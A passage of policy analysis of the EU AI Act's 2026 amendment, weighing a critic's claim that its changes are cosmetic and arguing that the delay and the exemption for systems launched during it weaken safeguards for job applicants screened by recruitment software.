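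Rules with different aims are harder to compare. Medical device law and Article 9 both require a thorough search for hazards, but only medical device law expressly lets a manufacturer weigh risks against benefits, so their risk management rules could be judged equivalent or not. Product laws also tend to focus on physical safety. A device that works less well on dark skin might pass a test of average safety, so the Commission would have to check for such gaps before it waived the Act's rules on data.

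### What did the 2026 amendment fix?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) describes the amendment's changes as "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act's real problems are overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the amendment has only given the EU more time.

That criticism is largely right for a company that sells recruitment software, which gets sixteen more months to comply and perhaps some simpler forms, but must still meet the same requirements for its program. It does not apply to a manufacturer of industrial robots, whose duties now come from another law, or to a maker of energy-saving software that is no longer high-risk under the narrower definition of a safety component. Authorities benefit too, since the Commission expects the AI Office to supervise certain systems with fewer than half the staff the member states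 would have needed.

Raposo also assumes that the original demands were excessive, but the cost figures cannot establish this. A cost of €220,000 may be too much for a tool used by ten small shops but reasonable for one that screens a million applicants.

For the people affected, the amendment went too far. During the sixteen-month delay, an employer that receives 12,000 applications a year will rank 16,000 people, and the Act will not require the provider to test for bias or a recruiter to oversee the ranking. Data protection and discrimination law still protect these applicants, but they mostly have to discover any problem themselves. They lose safeguards that the Act would have given them under the old timetable, so the European Union's claim in the preamble that its changes do not reduce protection is hard for them to accept.

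Supporters of the delay can answer that imposing the duties before the standards were finished would have created a lot of paperwork and little safety. A provider that has to guess how to test for bias may test badly, and an inspector without a benchmark may not notice. This is a fair argument for postponing the duties, but it does not explain why a system launched during the postponement should stay exempt afterwards. A biased program that goes on sale in 2027 can still be sorting applicants in 2035, long after the standards are finished. The legislators could have avoided this by keeping the original cut-off date for the exemption, or by giving private users a final deadline as they did for public authorities.
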